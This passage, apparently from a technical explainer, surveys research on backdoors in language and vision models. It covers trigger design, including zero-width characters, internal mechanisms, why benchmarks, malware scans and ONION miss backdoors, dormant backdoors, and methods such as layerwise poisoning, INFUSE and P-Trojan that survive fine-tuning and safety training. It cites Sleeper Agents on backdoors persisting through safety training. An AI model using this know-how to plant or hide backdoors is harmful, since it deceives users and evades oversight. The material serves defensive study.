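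The attacker can't choose the label in advance, because it depends on a classifier that does not exist yet. Suppose v, the vector the pretrained model produces for triggered reviews, has only two numbers, (1, −1). The classifier multiplies them by two weights and adds the results. A positive total means "genuine" and a negative one means "spam". If one shop's weights are 0.8 and 0.3, v scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and triggered reviews count as genuine. If another shop's weights are −0.2 and 0.6, v scores −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 and the same reviews count as spam. Both classifiers may sort ordinary reviews equally well, because those reviews have different vectors. Clean training data contain nothing close to v, so they do little to determine whether its score is positive or negative.

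A user who trains twice on the same data can get a different label for the same trigger, because the new classifier starts from random weights. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they repeated the user's training with different random starting points.

To solve this, they planted six triggers in BERT and in RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook. Each trigger had its own vector, and they placed the vectors far apart so that at least one would probably map to each label. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and spam detection. With the best trigger for each label, the average ASR was between 91.9% and 100%. Scores on clean texts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those of models without a backdoor. The triggers were rare but visible tokens, not zero-width characters.

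Zhang and colleagues report the best trigger for each label, which shows what an attacker could achieve with six attempts. A typical trigger did much worse in another team's test. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) downloaded the NeuBA model from Hugging Face, fine-tuned it, and put one trigger at the start of each text. The six ASRs ranged from 6.5% to 98.7% and averaged 31.0%. Their own version of the attack averaged 78.3% with the same six triggers. They may have tuned their own method more carefully than the rival one, but their results show that an attacker can't rely on any single trigger.

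Rarity mattered here as well, and triggers unlike anything in the user's data worked best. When Zhang and colleagues chose trigger tokens that also appeared in the user's spam data, the average attack success rate fell below 20%. The user's training directly changes what the model does with those tokens.

Shen and colleagues also tied triggers to fixed vectors, and measured the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger could reach. They repeated the planting and fine-tuning ten times and tried two ways of spacing the vectors. With the better spacing, eight triggers reached an average of 95% of the labels in a news dataset with four topics, but only 67.8% in a YouTube dataset with nine categories. Using 16 triggers raised the YouTube figure to 82%. An attacker who wants a particular label can therefore usually reach it, but has to try the triggers on the finished system to find out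 which one works.

They also counted how many copies of a trigger an attacker must insert to change the answer. For a set of short triggers, one copy was enough in single-sentence film reviews, but the much longer emails in Ling-Spam, a spam dataset, took about six on average. In terms of the invented scores, a long text has more words whose points the trigger must outweigh.

### Side effects on other tasks

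A backdoor built for one task can also accidentally disrupt others. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, planted ordinary single-label backdoors in four pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2. One backdoor used a politician's name as the trigger to make the model label a film review "negative". They then adapted the models to unrelated tasks and compared the models' labels for texts with and without the name.

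One of these tasks was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as "company", "athlete" and "plant". The adapted BERT model classified 6.1% of the clean entries as "animal". When the name replaced the first word of each entry, that share rose to 99.88%. In a version of the backdoor whose payload was the label "positive", the model classified 80.8% of the triggered entries as "album", up from 19.2%.

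The mechanism resembles that of NeuBA, although nobody had planned this effect. Training the model to label every triggered review "negative" seems to have given triggered texts similar vectors, and the new classifier then assigned nearly all of them to one category. These experiments probably show the effect at its strongest, because the researchers trained only the new classifier and left the backdoored weights unchanged. A user who fine-tunes the whole model might see a weaker effect.

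Side effects can reveal a backdoor. A user who notices that every article about a certain politician is classified as "animal" will suspect that something is wrong. The researchers found that an attacker can reduce these side effects. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text would avoid them entirely, because users would not come across any triggered texts.

### Inside a triggered model

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to that vector, a running total called the residual stream.

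In a backdoored BERT classifier, a few attention heads concentrate on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored versions and finds that these heads gave the trigger about as much attention as other tokens in the clean models, but much more in the backdoored ones. Shen and colleagues likewise identify altered attention as the main reason their attack works, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports distinctive attention patterns in poisoned generative models. These findings fit the shortcut explanation, since a model whose answer depends on one token has to draw its information from that token.

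Attention patterns show where a model gathers information but not how it turns that information into the payload. Overlapping groups of researchers at the French institute Inria studied that step in three 2026 papers. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

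Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. They found that the model recognises the trigger phrase within the first quarter of its layers. They then compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the choice of output language in ordinary text. Depending on the size of the model, the two lists shared three to six heads, or 18% to 43% of the distinct heads across both lists. The backdoor therefore relies partly on attention heads that the model already uses to write French.

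*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. Early attention heads combine the tokens of the trigger phrase at the position of its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the feed-forward network in the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words. The signal is hard to detect for much of this path. Probes, which are simple classifiers that identify a text's language from the model's internal vectors, still classified the text as English well into the later layers.

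Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Forensics* that the parts of a model that detect a trigger can differ from the parts that produce the behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then removed these features to see whether the model would stop switching languages, or added them to clean prompts to see whether it would start.

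Some features in the attention layers identified the trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on the output. Removing one group of them did not reduce the amount of triggered French at all, so a feature that helps detect a backdoor can be useless for removing it. In contrast, removing a selected group of features in the residual stream cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding a single residual-stream feature made 89% of prompts without the trigger continue in French.

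Khilar reached a similar conclusion by studying weights. Some weights in a backdoored model reveal the trigger, but resetting all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor did not depend on any single block of four layers, but it did depend on the first eight together. The model seems to have several routes from the trigger to the payload, so cutting one leaves others open.

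Among other things, the trigger changes how the model represents the rest of the text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, backdoored chat models to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. In the first layer of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a harmful request had much the same internal representation with the trigger as without it. By the middle layers, the representation with the trigger had moved towards those of harmless requests, and near the final layer it was closer to them than to those of harmful requests without the trigger.

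None of this work examined an invisible trigger in a small classifier. Detecting a zero-width character would probably be simpler if it becomes a single unknown token, because the model would not need several attention heads to assemble it from parts. The later steps might be similar, since a classifier also has existing mechanisms for producing each label, which a trigger could use.

### Near variants of a trigger

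An attacker may train a model on one exact trigger, but the model often responds to similar ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, calls language-model backdoors "fuzzy" for this reason. For most of the models the company tested, part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor, and corrupted or approximate versions could also activate it at high rates.

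A partial trigger may still cause a misclassification because training only requires the model to tell triggered texts from clean ones. If neither set contains partial triggers, the data doesn't determine how the model should treat them. Suppose the trigger that adds 6 points to "positive" is a phrase of three tokens, each worth 2. With one token missing, the hostile review scores 3 for "positive" and 2 for "negative", so the model still calls it positive, with a probability of 73%. With two missing, that probability drops to 27% and the attack fails.

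Li, Han and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three kinds of backdoor and shortened each trigger in ten ways. One trigger was a short phrase ending in a year. The whole phrase made Llama answer 66% of 50 harmful requests, and the year alone made it answer 54%. For Qwen, the figures were 58% and 32%. Another trigger was a made-up word. The whole word worked 70% of the time in Llama and 50% in Qwen, while its last three letters worked 32% and 6% of the time.

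The lowest of these figures are hard to interpret. Training a chat model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals in general, so it may answer some of the requests without any trigger. The high figures for longer fragments are better evidence that near variants of the trigger work.

The same team concluded that the trigger's position hardly matters, which their results only partly support. The ASR changed little for most of the backdoors, but for one in Llama it fell from 66% with the trigger at the start of the prompt to 18% with the trigger at the end.

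Khilar concludes that if several strings set off a suspect model's backdoor, the model may not contain enough information to identify which one the attacker chose. In that case, an investigator trying to recover the trigger can only hope to find an equivalent one.

The number of distinct zero-width triggers depends on the tokenizer. If it turns every word with a hidden character into the unknown token, all 24 characters in the BadNL list act as the same trigger. A byte-level tokenizer encodes each character differently, but some may share tokens. For example, the zero width space and the zero width non-joiner differ only in the last of their three bytes. A backdoor trained on one might therefore respond to the other, although none of these studies tested this. If so, ordinary Persian text, which contains the non-joiner, could set off a backdoor trained on the zero width space.

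## Why do standard tests miss a backdoor?

Standard tests miss a backdoor because most of them run the model on ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger. Malware scans look for harmful code in the file without running the model, so they miss a backdoor stored in the weights. The shop's classifier could therefore pass all the usual checks and still have a backdoor.

### Benchmark accuracy

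A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples, and a model's score is the share it labels correctly. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, planted a backdoor with an ASR of 100% in a BERT classifier for film reviews. The backdoored model labelled 90.88% of 1,821 clean sentences correctly, compared with 92.20% for BERT without a backdoor. The difference is 24 sentences, and on a test of this size chance alone can easily produce a gap of about a percentage point between two equally good models. On a set of tweets, one of their backdoored models scored slightly higher than the clean one (82.90% against 82.88%).

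The shop would not see such a gap anyway, because it has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with. It has only the accuracy figure on the model's page, which can be correct. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) assume that victims trust a model because they can reproduce its published evaluation. Reproducing the figure confirms only the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker deliberately preserved.

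### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

A large enough test might include the trigger by accident. If a fraction p of ordinary inputs contain it, each input lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Standard tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include its trigger. If the trigger appears in one input per million, 10,000 random test inputs have about a 1% chance of including it at least once. A 95% chance would take about three million inputs.

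| Inputs containing the trigger | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Even when a test includes the trigger, the tester may not notice. If the payload is the label "genuine", a triggered review that really is genuine still gets the right label. A triggered spam review gets the wrong one, but a classifier with 92% accuracy makes about 800 mistakes in 10,000 tests, so one more is easy to miss. If a thousand users of a popular model each ran 10,000 tests, about ten of them would encounter a one-in-a-million trigger, and each would see at most one extra error.

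Near variants of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, so p should be the share of all ordinary inputs that activate it, including those without the exact trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this share for three language models with backdoors that made them leak data. Of 5,000 general queries, 0.8% to 1.2% activated a backdoor with a one-word trigger, and about 0.1% activated one with a five-word trigger. At a rate of 1%, 500 ordinary queries would almost certainly activate the backdoor at least once, but at 0.1% the chance is 39%.

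The chance that a text contains a zero-width trigger depends on the character and on who writes the text. A tester would rarely find U+200B, the zero width space, in English reviews. But some emoji contain the zero width joiner, so customers who use them might soon activate a backdoor that responded to that character, making it easier to discover.

A tester who suspects a zero-width trigger can search for it directly. The BadNL list has only 24 zero-width characters, so inserting each one into 100 spam reviews takes 2,400 tests. If the trigger were a single character from the list and worked as reliably as in the BadNL experiments, these tests would expose it. Longer triggers are harder to find because the 24 characters can form almost eight million five-character sequences.

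### Reading the text and listing its code points

People often check a classifier by reading a sample of texts alongside the labels it gave them. This can catch a visible trigger, because a careful reader may notice that several spam reviews labelled "genuine" all contain the same meaningless word. With a zero-width trigger, the reader sees only spam with the wrong label. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which catalogues ways of concealing instructions in text, groups zero-width characters with white-on-white text and one-pixel fonts as methods that hide text from human readers.

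Listing a text's code points reveals a zero-width character, such as the U+200B in the altered "great", or a Cyrillic letter in an English word. It doesn't reveal a trigger made of ordinary English words, because their code points look normal.

If the shop's test reviews contain no hidden characters, however, the staff learn nothing about the classifier by listing the reviews' code points, because the list describes only the text. The check is useful on training data and on reviews that arrive after deployment. Even there, a hidden character is only a reason to look closer, because Persian spelling and emoji need some hidden characters.

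To investigate a single puzzling mistake, a tester can retype the review by hand, which leaves out any hidden character that copying and pasting would usually keep. If the classifier gets the pasted review wrong and the retyped one right, a hidden character is a likely cause.

### Safety test prompts

Developers of chat models also test them with sets of harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. A model whose backdoor makes it comply only when the trigger is present can still refuse every request in the set. Microsoft describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and assurance against unknown manipulation as harder. The shop's classifier doesn't refuse requests, so the nearest equivalent test would be a collection of spammers' known tricks, which would catch a trigger only if the trigger was already in the collection.

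A backdoor can be triggered by the length of the input rather than its wording, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor*. A model with such a backdoor can behave normally in a short conversation, then reveal its system prompt (the developer's confidential instructions) once the conversation passes a certain length. Reading the text or listing its code points would not turn up anything suspicious.

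The chance calculation also fails for this kind of trigger, because it assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If every test prompt is short, no number of them will activate a trigger that requires a long input, even though ordinary users may reach that length every day.

### Malware scans

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone uploads a change, and warns users if it finds an unsafe file. Pickle, a common format for model weights, can run code when someone loads the file, so according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site also displays and vets each pickle file's imports, the outside code that the file calls on.

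Neither scan tests how the model labels a text. A backdoored classifier can use the same code as a clean one, have the same number and arrangement of weights, and differ only in the weights' values. Fine-tuning changes these values in every clean model too, and a scanner has no list of forbidden values to compare them with. A clean scan result means only that the file contains no malware the scanner recognises.

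The scans can also miss the malicious code they were built to find. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits reports that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face and the scanners did not detect it.

### Filters for improbable words

Unlike the other checks, ONION, the defence that Qi and colleagues proposed, works on each text as it arrives. It looks for words that don't fit their surroundings, using GPT-2 to measure the text's perplexity (how hard it is to predict). It then deletes each word in turn and measures again. The suspicion score of word i is:

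fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is the perplexity without the i-th word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

Suppose a review has ten words and GPT-2 assigns each a probability of 0.1, which gives the review a perplexity of 10. An attacker then inserts a meaningless trigger word with a probability of one in 100,000, raising the perplexity to 23.1. Each word's score is the drop in perplexity when that word is deleted. Deleting the trigger brings the perplexity back to 10, so it scores 13.1. Deleting an ordinary word instead raises the perplexity to 25.1, because the trigger then makes up more of the text, so the ordinary word scores −2. Any threshold between −2 and 13.1 therefore separates the trigger from the other words. This example treats each word's probability as fixed, but it actually depends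 on the words before it.

On the backdoored film-review classifier, ONION reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 38%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It removed the trigger word from 690 of 912 triggered sentences, but 18% of those still got the attacker's label. It missed the trigger in the other 222, and all of those got the attacker's label. When the trigger was a whole fluent sentence, the ASR fell only to about 76%, probably because deleting one word from a fluent sentence does not make the text much easier to predict.

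ONION did worse in later tests with fluent triggers. *TrapVLA* (2026) applied it to instructions for models that control robots. With a threshold of 0, it detected 4 of 148 triggered instructions. Lowering the threshold to −5 raised the detection rate to 56.8%, but ONION then altered 94.6% of the clean instructions, probably because a threshold of −5 also deletes ordinary words, which score −2 in the worked example.

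Results also vary with the attack. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, one attack had an ASR between 1.6% and 50.2% under ONION, depending on the model, while three others stayed at 97.8% or higher. A trigger can also make a text more predictable. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), texts that used one style of sentence structure as the trigger had a perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean texts, so a filter for high perplexity would be more likely to flag the clean texts.

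None of these results covers a zero-width trigger, but ONION's method suggests what would happen. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ONION as scoring each stretch of text between spaces. Most software does not count U+200B as a space, so the altered "great" would be scored as one word. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the hidden character, and GPT-2 would probably assign it a very low probability inside an English word. ONION might therefore delete the whole word, which would remove the trigger but also a real "great" from the review. The filter would fail if it discarded hidden characters before scoring but then sent the original text to the classifier.

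### Tests before adaptation

A user who tests a model as downloaded may miss a backdoor that is still dormant. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with image models in *BadBone*. Their backdoor works only after the user adapts the model by prompt learning, which trains a border of pixels to put around every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

In the downloaded model, the trigger produced the attacker's label for 0.10% of images, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it did so for 96.9% to 99.2% of images on three tasks with ResNet50, a standard image network. Clean models adapted in the same way gave that label to 10.7% to 23.0% of triggered images. The original task has 1,000 labels, so even a model with no backdoor gives any one label to about 0.1% of images. The new tasks have only ten labels each, which raises that rate but cannot explain one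 near 99%.

The backdoored model would have beaten the clean one on an accuracy test. After both were adapted to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the backdoored ResNet50 scored 91.0% and the clean one 51.6%, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar images. The one warning sign was a drop in its accuracy on the original task, from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a user could have noticed by comparing it with the genuine ResNet50.

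Yang and colleagues also ran detectors that look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six backdoored models clean. A third detector, MNTD, gave strong warnings about the two models built on a network called BiT but missed most of the others. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the models passed because they were scanned while the backdoor was still dormant. Yang and colleagues, however, write that they ran all three detectors on the adapted models, so a user who repeated the Neural Cleanse and ABS scans after adaptation would still not have found the backdoor.

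A test cannot observe a payload that the model does not yet produce, so testing again after adaptation is necessary, but it is not enough. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with users who fine-tuned every weight on clean data. In a ResNet-50 model for satellite images, the attack success rate was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87% after it. Neural Cleanse flagged none of five such models before fine-tuning and one afterwards, for which it identified the wrong labels. A scanner designed for CLIP, a family of models that link images and text, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models.

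It is less clear how much the attacker must know about the user's task. Jin and colleagues found that earlier dormant backdoors often had an ASR of only 1% to 3% after full fine-tuning on a different kind of data. When they prepared their own attack for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger switched only 0.04% of images to the attacker's label. BadBone also works best when the user follows the publisher's advice on matching old labels to new ones. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, report an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. On five image datasets, its ASR was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterward. It also evaded seven detectors. Jin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so the two attacks have not been tested under the same conditions. Help Net Security reports that researchers have no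 record of BadBone in deployed systems.

Language models can change in the same way without further training. Zhan and colleagues planted behaviours that appear when a user compresses a model or merges it with another, as many users do before deployment. One of their backdoors made the model answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3% in the two main models as released. It was 95% in a Llama model and 73% in a Qwen model after a common kind of compression that stores the weights with fewer digits. Across all experiments, the planted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 combinations of model, behaviour and alteration.

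Repeating ordinary tests helps most when the planted behaviour needs no trigger. In another of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the released Llama model complied with only 6% of harmful requests, but with 76% after the same compression. A standard set of safety prompts would catch this if the user ran it on the compressed model. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that seem harmless but misbehave once a user fine-tunes them. Repeated tests can catch a true backdoor only if they include its trigger.

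Zhan and colleagues urge users to evaluate models in the form they will deploy. For a zero-width trigger, that form includes the tokenizer. If the shop's staff test the classifier with software that deletes hidden characters and then deploy it with software that keeps them, a backdoor can start working even though the weights haven't changed.

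## Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens many backdoors and removes some, but users can't rely on it to remove them all. In published tests, the attack success rate of ordinary backdoors after clean fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 100%. Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning usually remain much more effective. None of these tests used a zero-width trigger.

### What one training step does

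Fine-tuning consists of many small steps. At each step, the training software computes the gradient of the clean loss, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, r, is called the learning rate.

The backdoor loss has a gradient too. If g_c is the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, one clean step changes the backdoor loss by approximately:

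−r (g_b · g_c)

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used this formula to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor. Take a model with only two weights, a backdoor gradient of (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Clean gradient | g_b · g_c | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
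|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.03 | Reinforced |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | Untouched |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | +0.03 | Eroded |

Fine-tuning on clean data strengthens a backdoor when the weight changes that help the user's task also help the backdoor. This is plausible if the payload relies on parts of the model that the user's task also needs. For example, the French-switching backdoor in Gaperon relied on attention heads that the model also uses to produce ordinary French. Fine-tuning doesn't affect the backdoor if the two tasks depend on different weights, and it weakens the backdoor if the user's task changes the shared weights in the opposite direction.

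The formula holds for one small step. It leaves out terms that depend on r², which add up when the steps are large or there are thousands of them. It also predicts little change in the backdoor's loss at the start of fine-tuning. A well-planted backdoor already gives the payload a probability close to 1, so its loss and gradient are both close to zero. The loss starts to rise noticeably only after clean training has moved the weights some distance.

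Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on the backdoor's strength at release as well as the direction of the gradients. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the trigger's boost to the "genuine" score by 2 points. A triggered spam review on which "genuine" led by 1 point is now labelled "spam", but one on which it led by 4 points is still labelled "genuine". The attack success rate can therefore stay at 100% for a while as the backdoor weakens, and then drop quickly.

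Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found the same two factors. They compared versions of a backdoored model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in how well the two gradients agreed. In each comparison, the version with greater strength or closer agreement had a higher ASR after clean fine-tuning.

### Embedding rows the user never trains

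A rare trigger is partly protected from fine-tuning. The model looks up embedding rows only for tokens that occur in the text, so the gradient of the clean loss is exactly zero for the rows of absent tokens. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the shop's reviews contain 8,000 of them, the other 22,000 rows receive no gradient. After fine-tuning, a trigger among those 22,000 still has the embedding that the attacker gave it.

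The first of two exceptions is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, including weights the data don't involve. With typical settings for BERT, 3,000 steps would shrink an unused row by about 0.06%, which is unlikely to matter. Kurita and colleagues tried a very weak weight decay, and their backdoor kept an ASR of 100%.

The other exception applies to models that write text. Such a model chooses the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary, and many models use the same table of rows for these scores as for the input. In those models, training lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next, which changes their rows too. The change is usually small for a rare token because it is proportional to the probability the model gave that token. This exception doesn't apply to the shop's classifier, because it scores labels, not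 tokens.

For the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, the trigger also needs its own embedding row. If the tokenizer turns the trigger into the unknown token, any other text in the user's data that the tokenizer doesn't recognize will train the same row. The NeuBA backdoors likewise mostly failed when the user's data contained the trigger tokens.

A backdoor can fail even if fine-tuning leaves the trigger's embedding row unchanged, because the later layers have to turn that row into the payload, and fine-tuning changes those layers. To test how much the row contributes, Kurita and colleagues changed only the row in one version of their attack, making it resemble the rows of words that already indicate the attacker's label, such as "great" for "positive". After fine-tuning with a raised learning rate and smaller batches, this version had an attack success rate of 30% to 39%. The rate was 50%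 to 63% when they also trained the rest of the model to keep the two gradients from conflicting.

### The learning rate

The same experiments show how much depends on the user's settings. Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT using a few rare, meaningless words as triggers, then fine-tuned all its weights on clean data. For SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they got these ASRs when the attacker had the same data as the user:

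| Fine-tuning | No backdoor | Ordinary backdoor | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Higher learning rate, smaller batches | 6.3% | 39.5% | 63.1% |

When they changed one setting at a time for the strongest version, raising the learning rate to 2.5 times its usual value cut the ASR to 65%. Using smaller batches left it at 99.7%, and switching to a different optimiser left it at 100%. The learning rate therefore accounts for most of the drop.

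Kurita and colleagues tested whether the mismatch between the user's and attacker's learning rates had weakened the backdoor. They planted it with the user's harsher settings, and it survived no better. They suggest fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate that still works, though this can reduce performance on clean sentences. BERT without a backdoor scored 92.9% on them at the usual settings and 90.9% at the harsher ones.

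An attacker often won't have the user's data. When Kurita and colleagues planted the backdoor using other review collections, the strongest version still had an ASR of 100% at the usual settings and at least 50% at the harsher ones. The ordinary backdoor was less dependable, with an ASR of only 14.5% at the usual settings when planted with IMDb reviews.

Spam detection, the shop's task, was the hardest to attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the Enron set of company emails, the strongest version of the attack had an ASR of 57.8% and barely changed the filter's score on clean emails. The ordinary backdoor reached 97.1% but lowered the clean score from 99.0 to 41.0, so a user would have rejected the filter. Kurita and colleagues think spam resists the attack because spam emails contain so many strong signs of spam, such as repeated offers to get rich quickly. In the earlier example,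 the trigger would have to overcome a larger gap between the scores.

### Parts of the model that barely change

Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers much more than its lower ones. An ordinary backdoor also sits mostly in the upper layers, because the attacker trains it on the output of the last layer. Li and colleagues planted theirs so that the lower layers also responded to the trigger.

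They then fine-tuned on clean SST-2 sentences at five times the usual learning rate. The ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 12.0%, close to the 8.9% of a model with no backdoor. The Kurita team's gradient method reached 18.0%, but Li and colleagues tested it without the change to the trigger's embedding row that had made it strongest. Their own version reached 56.5%, with clean accuracy of 89.5% compared with 92.5% for the clean model. At the usual learning rate, all three backdoors still worked.

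They also found that the fine-tuned model's lower layers still reacted to the trigger and that the effect faded only in the top few layers. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning overwrote the later part of the path from trigger to payload and left the beginning intact.

The advantage was smaller on longer texts. SST-2 sentences average about 10 words and IMDb reviews about 230. When Li and colleagues planted the backdoor with SST-2 and fine-tuned on IMDb, their version had an ASR of only 15.0% with one trigger per review and 55.7% with ten.

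In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to models that control robots, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The trigger was an object in the scene, such as a blue mug, and the payload was a wrong movement. They found that fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements or read the robot's own position. Their method, INFUSE, plants the backdoor in the parts that change little.

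After clean fine-tuning on four sets of simulated tasks, INFUSE had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack on robot models, and 7.8% for an ordinary backdoor. ASR is defined unusually here: it measures how far the trigger lowers the robot's success rate, and is lower if the robot also does badly without the trigger. On one set of tasks, the robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger, a mug, and 2.0% with it. With a real robot arm, the average ASR was 79.8%, but even a normal model completed only 29.3% of those tasks.

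BadVLA is a weak baseline in this test because its design assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by planting their own backdoor in different parts of the model. Its ASR after fine-tuning was 10.8% when planted in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, and 42.2% when spread over the whole model. They chose the stable parts by observing what changed during fine-tuning on tasks like those in the test, which a real attacker might be unable to do. But INFUSE also reached an ASR of 91.7% on a different robot model and dataset.

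Freezing part of the model during fine-tuning, as many users do to save computing power, helps the attacker because any part of the backdoor in the frozen weights stays unchanged. This happened in the BadNets experiment with Swedish traffic signs.

### Safety training

Companies that release chat models also train them to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Unlike the shop's training, this is meant to change the model's behaviour in general. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether it removes backdoors. One of the backdoors made a model write code with security flaws when the trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues, it stayed active through reinforcement learning, in which the model tried out answers and training made those rated as helpful, honest and harmless more likely. In one version of the experiment, the model inserted flaws slightly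 more often afterwards, which could have been chance or a side effect of better coding.

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* could also persist through supervised training, in which the model learns from example answers, and through adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, point to the *Sleeper Agents* finding that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If the developers' inputs resembled the trigger without matching it, the model would learn to behave well on those inputs and deliver the payload only when the exact trigger appeared.

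Safety training removes some backdoors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. Backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers still had a high attack success rate after several rounds.

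Cao and colleagues traced the difference to the model's middle layers. There, a harmful request had much the same internal representation with a short trigger as without one. Training the model to refuse the plain request therefore also trained it to refuse the triggered one, which is the eroding case in the gradient formula. Presumably a long trigger changes the representation enough that the two requests depend on different weights. But a long trigger is also easier for a person to notice.

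### A backdoor built to persist

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) tests the gradient argument most directly. Its attack, P-Trojan, uses a trigger chosen so that the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions. Clean fine-tuning should then reinforce the backdoor, or at least not weaken it much.

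They planted backdoors in three small language models while training them to classify SST-2 sentences. The payload was a refusal to answer. They compared P-Trojan with an ordinary backdoor that used rare tokens, with one whose trigger they had optimised only to work at release, and with one made by editing the weights directly. They then fine-tuned each model on clean SST-2 data. The ASRs before and after were:

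| Model | Ordinary | Optimised for release | Edited weights | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 69% → 48% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 53% → 54% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 49% → 53% | 100% → 100% |

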